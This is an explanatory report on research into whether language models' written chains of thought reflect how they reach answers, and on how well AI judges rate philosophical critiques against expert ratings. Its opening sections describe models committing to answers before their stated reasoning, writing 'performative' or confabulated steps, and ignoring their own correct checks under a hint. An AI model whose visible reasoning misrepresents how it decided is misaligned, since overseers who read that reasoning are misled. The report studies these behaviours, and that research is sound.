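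The researchers also tested whether a model needed the low-scoring steps. Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy when it had to answer from a chain without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. They then trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 of its own shortened chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average chain shrank from 732 tokens to 488. The paper reports this as a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly the share of tokens that remained, so the actual reduction was one third.

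Pruning shows that a model can reach the answer without the deleted steps when given the remaining ones. But the model may have needed to write some of the deleted steps to find those that remained.

The count of decorative steps has a similar weakness. Each probability is measured by making the model answer right after the step, and early in a solution the model may give *y* a probability near zero whatever the step contains. A step such as "Let x be the length cut from each corner" could affect every later step and still score close to zero. This may be why later steps scored higher on average, even though studies of timing find that the end of a chain matters least.

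Comparisons between models at a single cut-off are also unreliable. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that models with different architectures differ in their baseline sensitivity to such changes, which could explain some of the difference between Qwen and Kimi.

### Is changing the numbers a fair test?

A sincere check can be redundant. Someone who adds up a bill correctly and then adds it up again will get the same total, but the second addition was still worth doing because it might have revealed a mistake. If the score counted every such check as decorative, it would be measuring whether the first attempt succeeded.

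The comparison with altered context is supposed to prevent this by putting mistakes into the earlier work that the check could catch. But altering the check itself can turn it into nonsense. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checked the result. The altered check begins with a stray 4 and ends with an unexplained fourth power of the cosine. The model's confidence in cot *x* changed by less than one part in a hundred billion. This is consistent with the model never having used its check, but also with it having read the altered check and rejected it as nonsense, as a careful mathematician would.

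Zhao and colleagues have better evidence from cases where the check stayed correct and only the earlier steps were wrong. In some of these, the model gave the wrong answer despite its own correct check. The researchers then *steered* the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations while it processed the check. They derived this pattern by comparing high-scoring steps with low-scoring ones. At best, steering made the model follow the check and give the right answer in about 51% of these cases, so the model could use the check but didn't do so by default.

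This is good evidence that correct checks sometimes go unused, but it doesn't establish how often a model would ignore a check that contradicted its own uncorrupted work. In the experiment, a single correct check contradicted a whole chain of altered numbers, and siding with the majority is a defensible policy in that situation.

*CASE* (2026) describes two other methods that don't rely on altered numbers: replacing the whole chain with dots and cutting it short. It cites a 2025 comparison that found both among the most reliable tests of faithfulness. Both test the chain as a whole more than any one sentence in it.

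Editing text can also exaggerate how much a model relies on its written reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared text editing with *activation patching*, in which researchers change a model's internal activations at a step without changing the words. They designed each change so that the model's answer should switch to one particular alternative if the model was using that step. By this test, Qwen3-4B used 76.9% of its stated steps, whereas editing the text of the same steps gave 88.2%.

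Both figures are far from what Zhao and colleagues found for the larger Qwen model, but the models, the tasks and the definitions of a used step all differ. A model probably relies more on its written reasoning when it has to carry a specific fact from one step to the next than when it adds unneeded steps to a familiar algebra problem.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

In March 2026, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, took another approach. They left the chain unedited and compared three ways of finding out a model's answer partway through it:

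- An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The researchers trained it to predict which of four options the model would finally choose.
- A forced answer comes from the model itself after the researchers cut the chain.
- A text reader, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees only the question and the chain so far. It predicts the final choice or replies that it can't tell.

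If the probe and the forced answer are right long before the reader is, the model has an answer that doesn't yet appear in its text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*. They tested two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The easy questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and the hard ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

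On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, and the reader caught up later. On the hard questions, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers summarised this pattern as the difference between the rates at which two methods' accuracy rose along the chain. A value near 0 means that both rose at nearly the same rate.

| Model | Probe and reader, easy | Probe and reader, hard | Forced answer and reader, easy | Forced answer and reader, hard |
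|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 | 0.334 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the gap almost disappears on hard questions. For GPT-OSS it only narrows, so difficulty is not the whole explanation.

One easy question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual choice with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

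The size of the gap depends partly on the reader's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told the reader not to solve the question, to treat a discussion of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" when in doubt. A reader more willing to guess would have named an answer sooner, which would have narrowed the gap. The comparison fairly measures when the text shows a preference, but text that doesn't yet show one isn't necessarily a pretense.

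A model's answer can also change after the probe reaches high confidence. In another example, the question was about the output of a line of Python code. At first the probe predicted the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model considered each choice. At step 38 the model identified the question as specifying Python 3, and both the text and the probe changed to a different answer, so stopping the model at 90% would have given the wrong one.

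On average, stopping early reduces accuracy only slightly. Ending DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the easy questions as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's accuracy.

### Are changes of mind fake?

A model seems most like it is thinking when it writes "Wait" or "Actually, that's wrong". Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes ignore these self-checks, which suggests that some are fake. *Reasoning Theater* contains the main evidence that they can be genuine.

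Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark every step at which a model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. These changes of mind were about half as common in chains where the probe stayed at least 90% confident from beginning to end as in the other chains. DeepSeek-R1 made 0.020 per step in the confident chains and 0.045 in the others, and GPT-OSS made 0.053 and 0.096. The difference suggests that changes of mind are not just a habit of style, which should be equally common in both groups.

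The paper's abstract goes further and places these changes of mind "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the rates support a weaker claim. Combined with each model's overall rate, they imply that roughly one in seven of DeepSeek-R1's changes of mind, and one in ten of GPT-OSS's, came in chains where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. The remaining chains were all those that failed this confidence test, and some of them may not contain a large shift either.

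The researchers also found no consistent link between when a model reconsidered and when the probe's confidence jumped. On easy questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a jump as in stretches without one. On hard questions this pattern disappeared, and the results changed with the number of steps counted. So reconsidering is more common when a model is unsure, but a particular "Wait" doesn't reliably mark the moment when its belief changed.

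The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. The reader in *Reasoning Theater* had instructions to mark only genuine changes of course, which would exclude routine checks that confirm the answer. Most of Zhao and colleagues' examples of fake thinking are such checks. Du and colleagues' results fit both papers' findings. When a small Qwen model answered correctly without its long-reasoning mode, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were the steps most likely to make a real difference, although most steps of every kind made none.

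### How much of a chain comes after commitment

Two later studies tracked the answer step by step across a wider range of problems. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues tested nine open models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. At each step, they estimated how strongly the model favoured the correct answer using a *logit lens*, which converts a model's internal activations into next-word probabilities. They then checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text.

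The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. The rest were mismatches, where the model appeared to favour the answer before writing it or wrote it without appearing to favour it. Of 168,302 recorded mismatches, 58.0% were what Li and colleagues call *confabulated steps*, at which the internal probability barely moved. In one example, a 14-billion-parameter model was asked which of five students had the greatest average speed. It gave the right answer a probability of 0.97 after the first step, then correctly calculated everyone's speed over ten more steps before answering Evelyn.

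The 58% is a share of mismatches, not of all steps, and it depends on a loose definition. The formal criterion requires a mismatch and a change in probability of less than 0.02, but it doesn't require the probability to be high. Li and colleagues report that, in 314 chains they examined, the model's preferred answer never changed during a confabulated step. They had selected those steps because the probabilities barely changed, so this result was nearly guaranteed.

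The logit lens can also measure how ready a model is to say an answer rather than whether it knows the answer. In one proof, a model showed that a quantity was at least 16, and the lens gave 16 a probability of zero. One step later, the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability rose to 1.

Their interventions are more convincing because they test what the steps do. In one, the researchers replaced the words of a confabulated step with words from a different problem's chain. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. It fell by 2.0 points when they did the same to a neighbouring step, and by 2.1 for a random step. The confabulated steps therefore contributed less to accuracy than other steps, although hardly any single step was essential.

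In the other intervention, they cut the chain at a confabulated step and forced the model to answer. On logical deduction problems, accuracy was 8.0 points higher than when they cut at a neighbouring step. On mathematics and graduate-level science, accuracy did not differ. On one set of symbolic logic problems, replacing the words of a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so some of the steps that supposedly had no effect did affect the answer.

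A chain of thought may still be useful when the model commits to an answer early. On a planning test called ProsQA, models were nearly always wrong without a chain of thought and right more than 94% of the time with one. ProsQA was also among the tests with the lowest timing agreement between the internal signal and the text. Li and colleagues report that chains of thought helped most where timing agreement was lowest, but this relationship disappears if ProsQA is left out.

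In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (June 2026) made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning instead of using a logit lens. They discarded problems that the model could solve without a chain of thought. The model's confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest.

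That jump came well before the end. Google's Gemma 4 model often reached its answer after 13% to 23% of the chain, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. The timing differed more between model families than between easy and hard tasks. Scalena and colleagues had already removed the questions that a model could answer immediately, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict *Reasoning Theater*, where those questions made easy tasks look so performative.

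They also altered numbers before and after the jump in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to AIME problems. Changing 20% of the numbers before the jump left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for the same change after it. The comparison isn't quite even, because when the researchers altered the early part, they also removed everything after it, including steps that might have corrected the errors. Changing half of the numbers after the jump left the answer intact in only 72% of runs, so the model could still lose an answer it already had.

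### What a judge can learn from the text

Du and colleagues tested how much a reader can learn from the words of a chain of thought alone, without probes or forced answers. In one geometry solution, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem set-up and should check again. This had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. That remark led it to find a misplaced minus sign and raised its chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. The wording of the two remarks doesn't show that the second mattered more.

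To test this more widely, Du and colleagues asked AI judges to pick out the steps that changed a small Qwen model's chance of reaching its answer by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of steps did. The researchers scored the judges' rankings on a scale where a perfect judge gets 1 and guessing gets about 0.02. Because the measurements are noisy, they estimated that the highest score anyone could expect was roughly 0.6. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that.

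Training helped mostly on wrong answers, where judges trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30, compared with 0.065 to 0.10 on right answers. Some of their success on wrong answers may come from a shortcut, since the decisive step there is often the statement of the final answer. All the judges were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and a leading model might do better. But among the trained judges, larger ones did hardly better than the smallest, which suggests that much of the information they need isn't in the text.

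How much this matters depends on what the judge wants to know. A judge who wants to know whether an argument supports its conclusion can assess the text alone. The calculations about Evelyn are a good argument even if the model had picked Evelyn before writing them, so it would be a mistake for this judge to mark them down because the model didn't use them to reach its answer.

Written reasoning gives a judge much less evidence about why the model gave its answer or how carefully it considered the alternatives. Five checks in a chain of reasoning are not five independent confirmations, because the model may have written them all after settling on its answer and might have ignored any that contradicted it. A judge can verify a check by redoing it, but should give the model little credit for having written one, especially on an easy question.

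The risk is greatest when something other than the reasons has already decided the answer, as with the unfaithful umbrella advice at the beginning of this report. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 100 descriptions of personal disputes in which most readers had blamed the author. The model sided with the author 37% of the time without a hint, and 95% of the time with a hint that the author was not in the wrong. With the hint, the share of responses in which any written step made a real difference fell from 58% to 15%.

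The test was possible because the verdict had only two options, so the researchers could check repeatedly which one the model was going to give. Nearly all the evidence in this area comes from questions with a short, definite answer. A long policy recommendation has no one-word answer that researchers could make the model give halfway through, and its conclusion may change gradually as the model writes. For such texts, a judge can't currently establish which reasons the model used and can only assess whether the reasons are good.

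## Testing AI judges against expert ratings of arguments

To test how well AI judges assess reasons, researchers need arguments that people have already assessed carefully. The Aunt Dahlia example comes from a dataset made for this purpose, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Cooper and colleagues collected position texts on ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety, and critiques of each. Experts then rated the critiques, taking about 5 to 15 minutes for a short one. An AI judge does well on LMCA if its ratings match theirs.

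The version in their September 2025 paper had 442 position texts and 951 rated critiques, about half of them written by models. By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 560 position texts and 1,461 critiques.

### The seven ratings

The experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- *Centrality* is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength* is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
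- *Correctness* is the share of the critique that is true, including parts that don't matter to the position.
- *Clarity* is how precisely a careful reader can work out what the critique means. A dense proof can get full marks.
- *Dead weight* is the share of the text that makes no argument, clarifies nothing and gives no relevant information.
- *Single issue* is whether the critique sticks to one objection. It describes the critique without grading it.
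- *Overall* is the critique's quality, all things considered. Raters start from strength multiplied by centrality and adjust for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

Several of the rubric's rules deal with empty rebuttals, although the rubric doesn't use that term. A critique that says only "The position does not justify its claims" should get zero for strength, because it doesn't identify a flaw. If a position text says that 10% of people isn't many, a critic who replies that 10% is quite a lot should score low unless they explain why. A critic also gets no credit for saying that a policy could have other downsides without naming one, since the policy's supporters already know that. The rubric's example of dead weight is the complaint that a text "doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue", without saying which complexities or why they matter.

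The rule that appeals to authority earn no strength is stricter than the definition of an empty argument. Under this rule, "most philosophers think dualism is false" gets zero as an objection to dualism, even though expert opinion is usually at least a relevant reason in everyday argument.

The rubric also limits how charitably raters read. They take both texts fairly literally, and if a position is ambiguous, they give most weight to the plausible reading that is worst for the critique. This makes it harder for a rater to supply a missing link and credit the critic with it, but some temptation remains. Cooper and colleagues found it hard to score vague critiques that hinted at an obvious good objection without quite making it. They say models sometimes make a correct point apparently by accident, then show in the next sentences that they haven't understood it.

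No single rating measures emptiness. A critique can score zero for strength because it gives no reason or because its reason is wrong, and bad arguments don't count as dead weight. The ratings are more informative together, since a mistaken critique usually scores low on correctness as well as strength, while a vague complaint can have no strength and a lot of dead weight without containing anything false.

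### Why the experts rate arguments, not conclusions

A rater can assess an objection to utilitarianism without knowing whether the theory is true. Cooper and colleagues compare two objections. One uses cases like the trolley problem, in which people's moral judgements seem to depend on more than consequences, and the other is Bob's objection about infinite amounts of good. The trolley objection is more central to the theory but relies on intuition, whereas Bob's is easier to make airtight. People who disagree about utilitarianism could agree with this comparison.

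Rating a critique is harder when the position text leaves out context. One text in the dataset argues that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, which roughly hold that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone. Many people find such views compelling, so the critique seems fairly strong at first sight. But philosophers have well-known replies to these views, and a rater has to decide whether those replies should count against the critique. If the position text had discussed person-affecting views, the rater could check whether the critique answered what the text said.

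Cooper and colleagues tested how far experts agree by having four people independently rate the same 52 critiques. Two others rated some of them. The raters then met for seven to eight hours to discuss their disagreements. They were told to change a rating only because of something in the argument, not because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right.

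Most of the large disagreements were about what a text meant or how much detail a refutation needs. In one of the three that remained large, the position text proposes ethnic quotas for every residential district, with forced relocation if the quotas fail. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters couldn't agree on how far someone who proposes forced relocation must already have considered that right.

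This is decent evidence for the approach, though it comes from a few people who worked closely together. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

### Multiplying strength by centrality

Raters score how much a critique weakens a claim and how much the position depends on that claim. They multiply the two scores because a critique does the position little harm if either is low. A product of 0.25 means that a reader who had found the position fully convincing should become 25% less confident in it.

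Centrality can sometimes be calculated with simple arithmetic. Suppose the position is that the library will probably find the money for Sunday opening, because either of two funders could pay for it and each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 75%. A critique that rules out one funder lowers this to 50%, a third less, so its centrality is about 1/3. If the critique fully proves its point, its strength is 1, and centrality times strength is also 1/3.

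The other reason to multiply the two scores is that raters often can't tell which one should be low. One position text defends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly on the grounds that it frees them from voting strategically. The critique describes a voter, Alice, who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose but fears that B might beat A, she should vote strategically, for A alone.

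One expert gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Both gave it 0.35 overall, and multiplying centrality by strength gives similar results, about 0.34 and 0.32, even though the experts seem to disagree about how well the critique works. When a rater defines a critique's target more narrowly, the critique looks more successful but less important. Cooper and colleagues therefore never compare strength or centrality alone when they score a judge.

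Multiplying centrality by strength also prevents a critic from gaining by adding bad objections. Suppose a critique refutes a claim that half of a position depends on, so its centrality is 0.5 and its strength is 1. The critic then adds an objection to the other half that fails completely. Centrality rises to 1 and strength falls to 0.5, so the product stays at 0.5, while correctness falls. A judge that rewarded the number of objections would raise its score here, but the experts would not.

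### The is/ought critique that Claude Opus 4 rated 0.9

In the Aunt Dahlia example, the first critique identifies an "ought" in the premise that she believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. But that premise only reports her belief. Someone who thinks Bertie has no duty to marry anybody can accept it, as long as they reject the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. The moral content is therefore in the second premise, according to both this reasoning and the second, longer critique.

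Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the first critique almost as highly as the experts rated the second:

| Rating | First critique, three experts | First critique, Opus 4 | Second critique, three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0 to 0.10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0 to 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
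| Overall | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1 |

Opus 4 matched the experts on every dimension that didn't depend on whether the objection was right. In its written evaluation, it even noted that the first premise is "grammatically descriptive" because it describes what someone believes, which should have changed its verdict. But it then argued that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", called this a well-known fallacy, and described the critique as "devastating". The position text had already explained that this premise is only about what a person believes, and neither the critique nor Opus 4 answered that well.

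Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of Opus 4's largest mistakes, but of a fairly typical kind, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models worked examples first made their reasoning more thorough and prevented some such failures. "You have smuggled in an ought" is the standard objection to arguments of this type and is often correct, so Opus 4 may have recognised the objection without checking whether it applied. Its written evaluation can't show whether this happened, because a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its score.

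The first critique gives a reason, but the reason is mistaken. If the first premise made a moral claim, the position text would have started from an "ought" and the objection would succeed. An empty version of the critique would give no reason, as in "The argument is valid, but it does not truly bridge the gap between 'is' and 'ought'". A judge could reject that version just by noticing that the reason is missing, but to reject the real critique it has to work out what the premise commits someone to. Opus 4 failed at this harder task, and the example doesn't show whether it would have rejected the empty version.

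### Scoring a judge on a pair of critiques

The main measure in the 2025 paper is the *weighted pairwise ranking error*. It compares two critiques of the same position. Let *a* be the expert's overall rating of the better critique and *b* the rating of the worse one. The judge's error on the pair is

- 0 if it rates the better critique higher,
- (a − b) / 2 if it rates them equally,
- a − b if it rates the worse critique higher.

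If a judge ranks a critique that the expert rated 0.45 below one rated 0.43, the error is only 0.02, because a difference that small may be noise. The researchers average the errors over all pairs for each position, then over positions.

They took the expert ratings from Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset. Cooper gave the first Aunt Dahlia critique 0 and the second 1, so *a* − *b* is 1, the largest gap possible. Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9, but the paper doesn't report its score for the second. If Opus 4 scored the second critique above 0.9, its error on this pair is 0. If it gave exactly 0.9, the error is 0.5, and if it gave less, the error is 1.

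So Opus 4 could have rated a worthless critique 0.9, meaning that it almost refuted the position, and still received a perfect score for the pair by rating the better critique 0.95. It could also have got the order right just by giving the longer critique the higher rating.

The paper's second measure does catch this kind of error. For any critique that the expert found reasonably clear, it adds up the differences between the judge's ratings and the expert's, with these weights:

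error = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

On the first critique, Opus 4's ratings differ from Cooper's by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product of strength and centrality, and 1 on correctness. Its error is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, about three times its average of 0.242 across the dataset.

A drawback of absolute ratings is that they depend heavily on how generous a judge is in general. The average overall rating in the dataset was only a little over 0.3, and only a few leading models had a lower squared error on the overall rating than a judge that gave every critique that average. The ranking error ignores generosity, and by that measure a judge that gives every critique the same score does no better than guessing.

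### Scores in 2025

Random guessing had a ranking error of 0.173 over 856 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest error at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090, but these three scores are too close to rank the models reliably. Opus 4 had an error of 0.099, and GPT-4o, which overrated the legal exam judgments, had an error of 0.146. Two small models did no better than guessing.

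Guessing would give an average error of half the average rating gap, and getting every pair backwards would give an error of the full gap, about 0.346. GPT-5's error of 0.080 is 23% of that. GPT-5 was clearly sensitive to argument quality, but it still made many errors on pairs that Cooper had rated differently.

Some of these errors may come from the instructions. The experts used a rubric several pages long that included the rules about literal reading, authority and unnamed downsides. For the ranking test, the models got a short prompt that asked for an overall rating and explained what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 meant. A model that gave some credit for an appeal to authority would lose marks under a rule that was not in its prompt.

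Extended reasoning (a long chain of thought before the reply) made little difference:

| Judge | Error without extended reasoning | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |

All the differences are small compared with the margins of error, which are around 0.02. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

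But the prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models in the table's first column wrote out some reasoning before giving a rating. A small evaluation in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which is mainly about fine-tuning a judge on these ratings, comes closer to comparing reasoning with no reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.050 when it reasoned in writing and 0.065 when it gave only a number. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller model, the errors were 0.100 and 0.108. Some written reasoning therefore seems to help a strong judge, even if the 2025 models gained little from more of it.

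Opus 4.8's error is also well below GPT-5's 0.080. The two tests didn't use the same set of critiques, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other tests in the *Conceptual Reasoning Index*. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the others 20% each:

- *ACCoRD* checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than it gives A alone.
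- *DTBench* has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model interacts with copies of itself.

A score of 0 corresponds to guessing, and 100 to the highest possible score on all three. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 ± 2.1.

No model could be expected to reach 100, because the human ratings in LMCA are noisy. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that even an ideal judge would score about 85 on LMCA. If it also got full marks on the other two tests, its index would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

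The index only partly measures how well models judge arguments. Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so scores on that part can barely rise. Opus 5 scored 73.6 on the index, so it must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, even if it scored 100 on both other tests. Cooper and colleagues describe the highest LMCA scores as still well below the ceiling.

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, the LMCA score in the index is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. It is a different measure from the 2025 ranking error. A correlation doesn't penalise a judge for rating everything too generously. A judge that rated every critique exactly 0.3 higher than the experts did would get a perfect score, even though it gave worthless critiques 0.3. The inflated ratings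 wouldn't affect which of two critiques the judge rated higher, but they would matter to someone who used the judge to decide whether an objection was serious enough to act on.

The best score in August has probably been beaten by now, because scores had been rising roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and companies released stronger models after August. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach the ceiling on LMCA in about August 2027.

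### What could distort the scores

LMCA relies heavily on one rater, Cooper, who had rated all but 16 of its 1,461 critiques by August 2026. The dataset had 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of the critiques had only one rating. A judge that shared Cooper's tastes would score higher than an equally good judge that didn't.

The other experts' ratings suggest that this is a moderate problem. On the second measure from 2025, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208 on the same critiques. Two other experts' ratings were also closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were. But individual ratings are noisy. In the 52-critique test, Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123. Cooper then rechecked most of these ratings, before seeing the others' ratings or discussing them, and the difference fell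 to 0.077.

Style is a more serious problem. Model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques that the researchers wrote have a recognisable style and are almost always strong. A judge could therefore score well by recognising who wrote a critique, without following its argument, and Cooper and colleagues suspect this wouldn't be very difficult. Except in some early cases, the raters didn't see who wrote a critique, but they could often tell, which may have biased their own ratings somewhat.

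The researchers' selection of model-written critiques has the opposite effect. They generated a large number, had their best AI judges rate them all, and kept mainly those on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly. This makes the test efficient by leaving out critiques that every judge can see are bad, but it also selects for weak critiques that AI judges overrate.

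Nobody knows how far these two biases cancel out, so an LMCA score can't be read as a judge's error rate on ordinary text. It is more useful for comparing judges, though the selection may disadvantage models that resemble the judges used as filters. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) used LMCA to compare four open models before and after they were trained to avoid risk, and found little change in their conceptual reasoning.

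The scores also don't separate empty critiques from mistaken ones. Dead weight comes closest to measuring emptiness, but it counts for 5% of the second measure from 2025 and isn't scored separately in the index. LMCA contains only attempts to refute a position, so it doesn't test whether a judge would notice an empty concession.

Researchers could reduce the problem of style by leaving out the model-written critiques. A judge couldn't then score well by spotting a model's writing, although it might still gain by favouring the long critiques that the dataset's makers wrote.

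## What AI and human judges respond to when support is weak

An LMCA score measures how closely a judge's ratings follow an expert's. It doesn't show which features of a text affected the judge's ratings, because the critiques in the dataset differ in many ways at once. To isolate the effect of support, researchers have to change it and leave the rest of the text alone. Psychologists have run experiments like this on people since the 1970s, and the most famous one used a justification with almost no content.

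### "Because I have to make copies"

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, describe an experiment with 120 people at a copying machine in a New York university. Just before someone started copying, an experimenter asked to go first, in one of three ways:

- with no reason: "May I use the xerox machine?"
- with an empty reason: "because I have to make copies"
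- with a real reason: "because I'm in a rush"

Everyone who asks to use a copier has to make copies, so the empty reason adds nothing to the request. The researchers called it *placebic* information. They reasoned that people who considered the content would treat an empty reason like no reason, while people who habitually granted favours that came with a reason would treat it like a real one.

A favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and as large if the experimenter had more.

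| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues found that an empty reason worked as well as a real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. They concluded that people respond to the form of a request when little is at stake and start to think when the favour takes effort.

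Popular accounts usually report only the results for small favours. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman criticises one such account, a business book that calls "because" a magic word. With small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the empty one and 62.5% when given the real one, so the real reason worked better than the empty one. The samples are also tiny. The gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of five people, and its standard error is 14 percentage points. The evidence that an empty reason helps more with small favours than with large ones is even weaker, with a difference of 33 points and a standard error of 19.

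Folkes partially replicated the experiment, also at copying machines, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). Two of the
studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result. People were less willing to help someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. But Folkes used different wording from the original. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

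Even a solid replication would be weak evidence about how people judge arguments. Letting a stranger copy five pages is a small favor, and someone may agree to it without believing that the reason was any good. A person whose task is to assess reasons has more cause to read them, though a rater with far too little time, like the hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment, may be an exception.

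### Nonsense, circular explanations and expertise

In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate the profundity of grammatical sentences assembled at random from impressive-sounding words. Many people found at least some profundity in them, and those who found more tended to do worse on tests of reflective thinking. This is evidence that wording alone can create an impression of depth. However, the sentences aren't arguments, because they offer no reasons for anything. Someone who is moved by a mystical-sounding slogan might still notice a missing reason in a budget proposal.

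*Whispering sweet nothings*, a review of how salespeople undermine home-loan disclosures, cites experiments on something closer to empty justifications. In one, people had difficulty noticing that an explanation was circular when it restated the claim in different enough words. The software that tests whether a premise is identical to the conclusion has the same weakness. In another experiment, irrelevant details about the brain made explanations of psychological findings more convincing.

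Expertise gave some protection in a third experiment, in which people rated the quality of a research abstract with or without an added mathematical formula. The formula raised the ratings given by people with postgraduate degrees in most fields, but not by those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. The protection probably came from being able to read the formula rather than from expertise in general.

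Lack of knowledge also matters when advice comes from AI systems. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking in health, cites earlier work in which plausible advice led people to trust wrong information, especially when they knew little about the subject. An explanation helps only if readers can check it, and the paper also cites a study in which explanations of every kind did little to improve the decisions of people with limited knowledge.

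### Style against evidence in counter-arguments

Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024), in *Auditing Counterfire*, tried to separate an argument's style from its evidence. They collected 32,000 counter-arguments to political posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Language models wrote nearly all the counter-arguments, using the same retrieved evidence but following different instructions about style. The *justification* style called for facts, common ground and references, and the *reciprocity* style called for questions that draw the reader in. In a survey, 1,879 people ranked GPT-3.5's replies against human-written ones.

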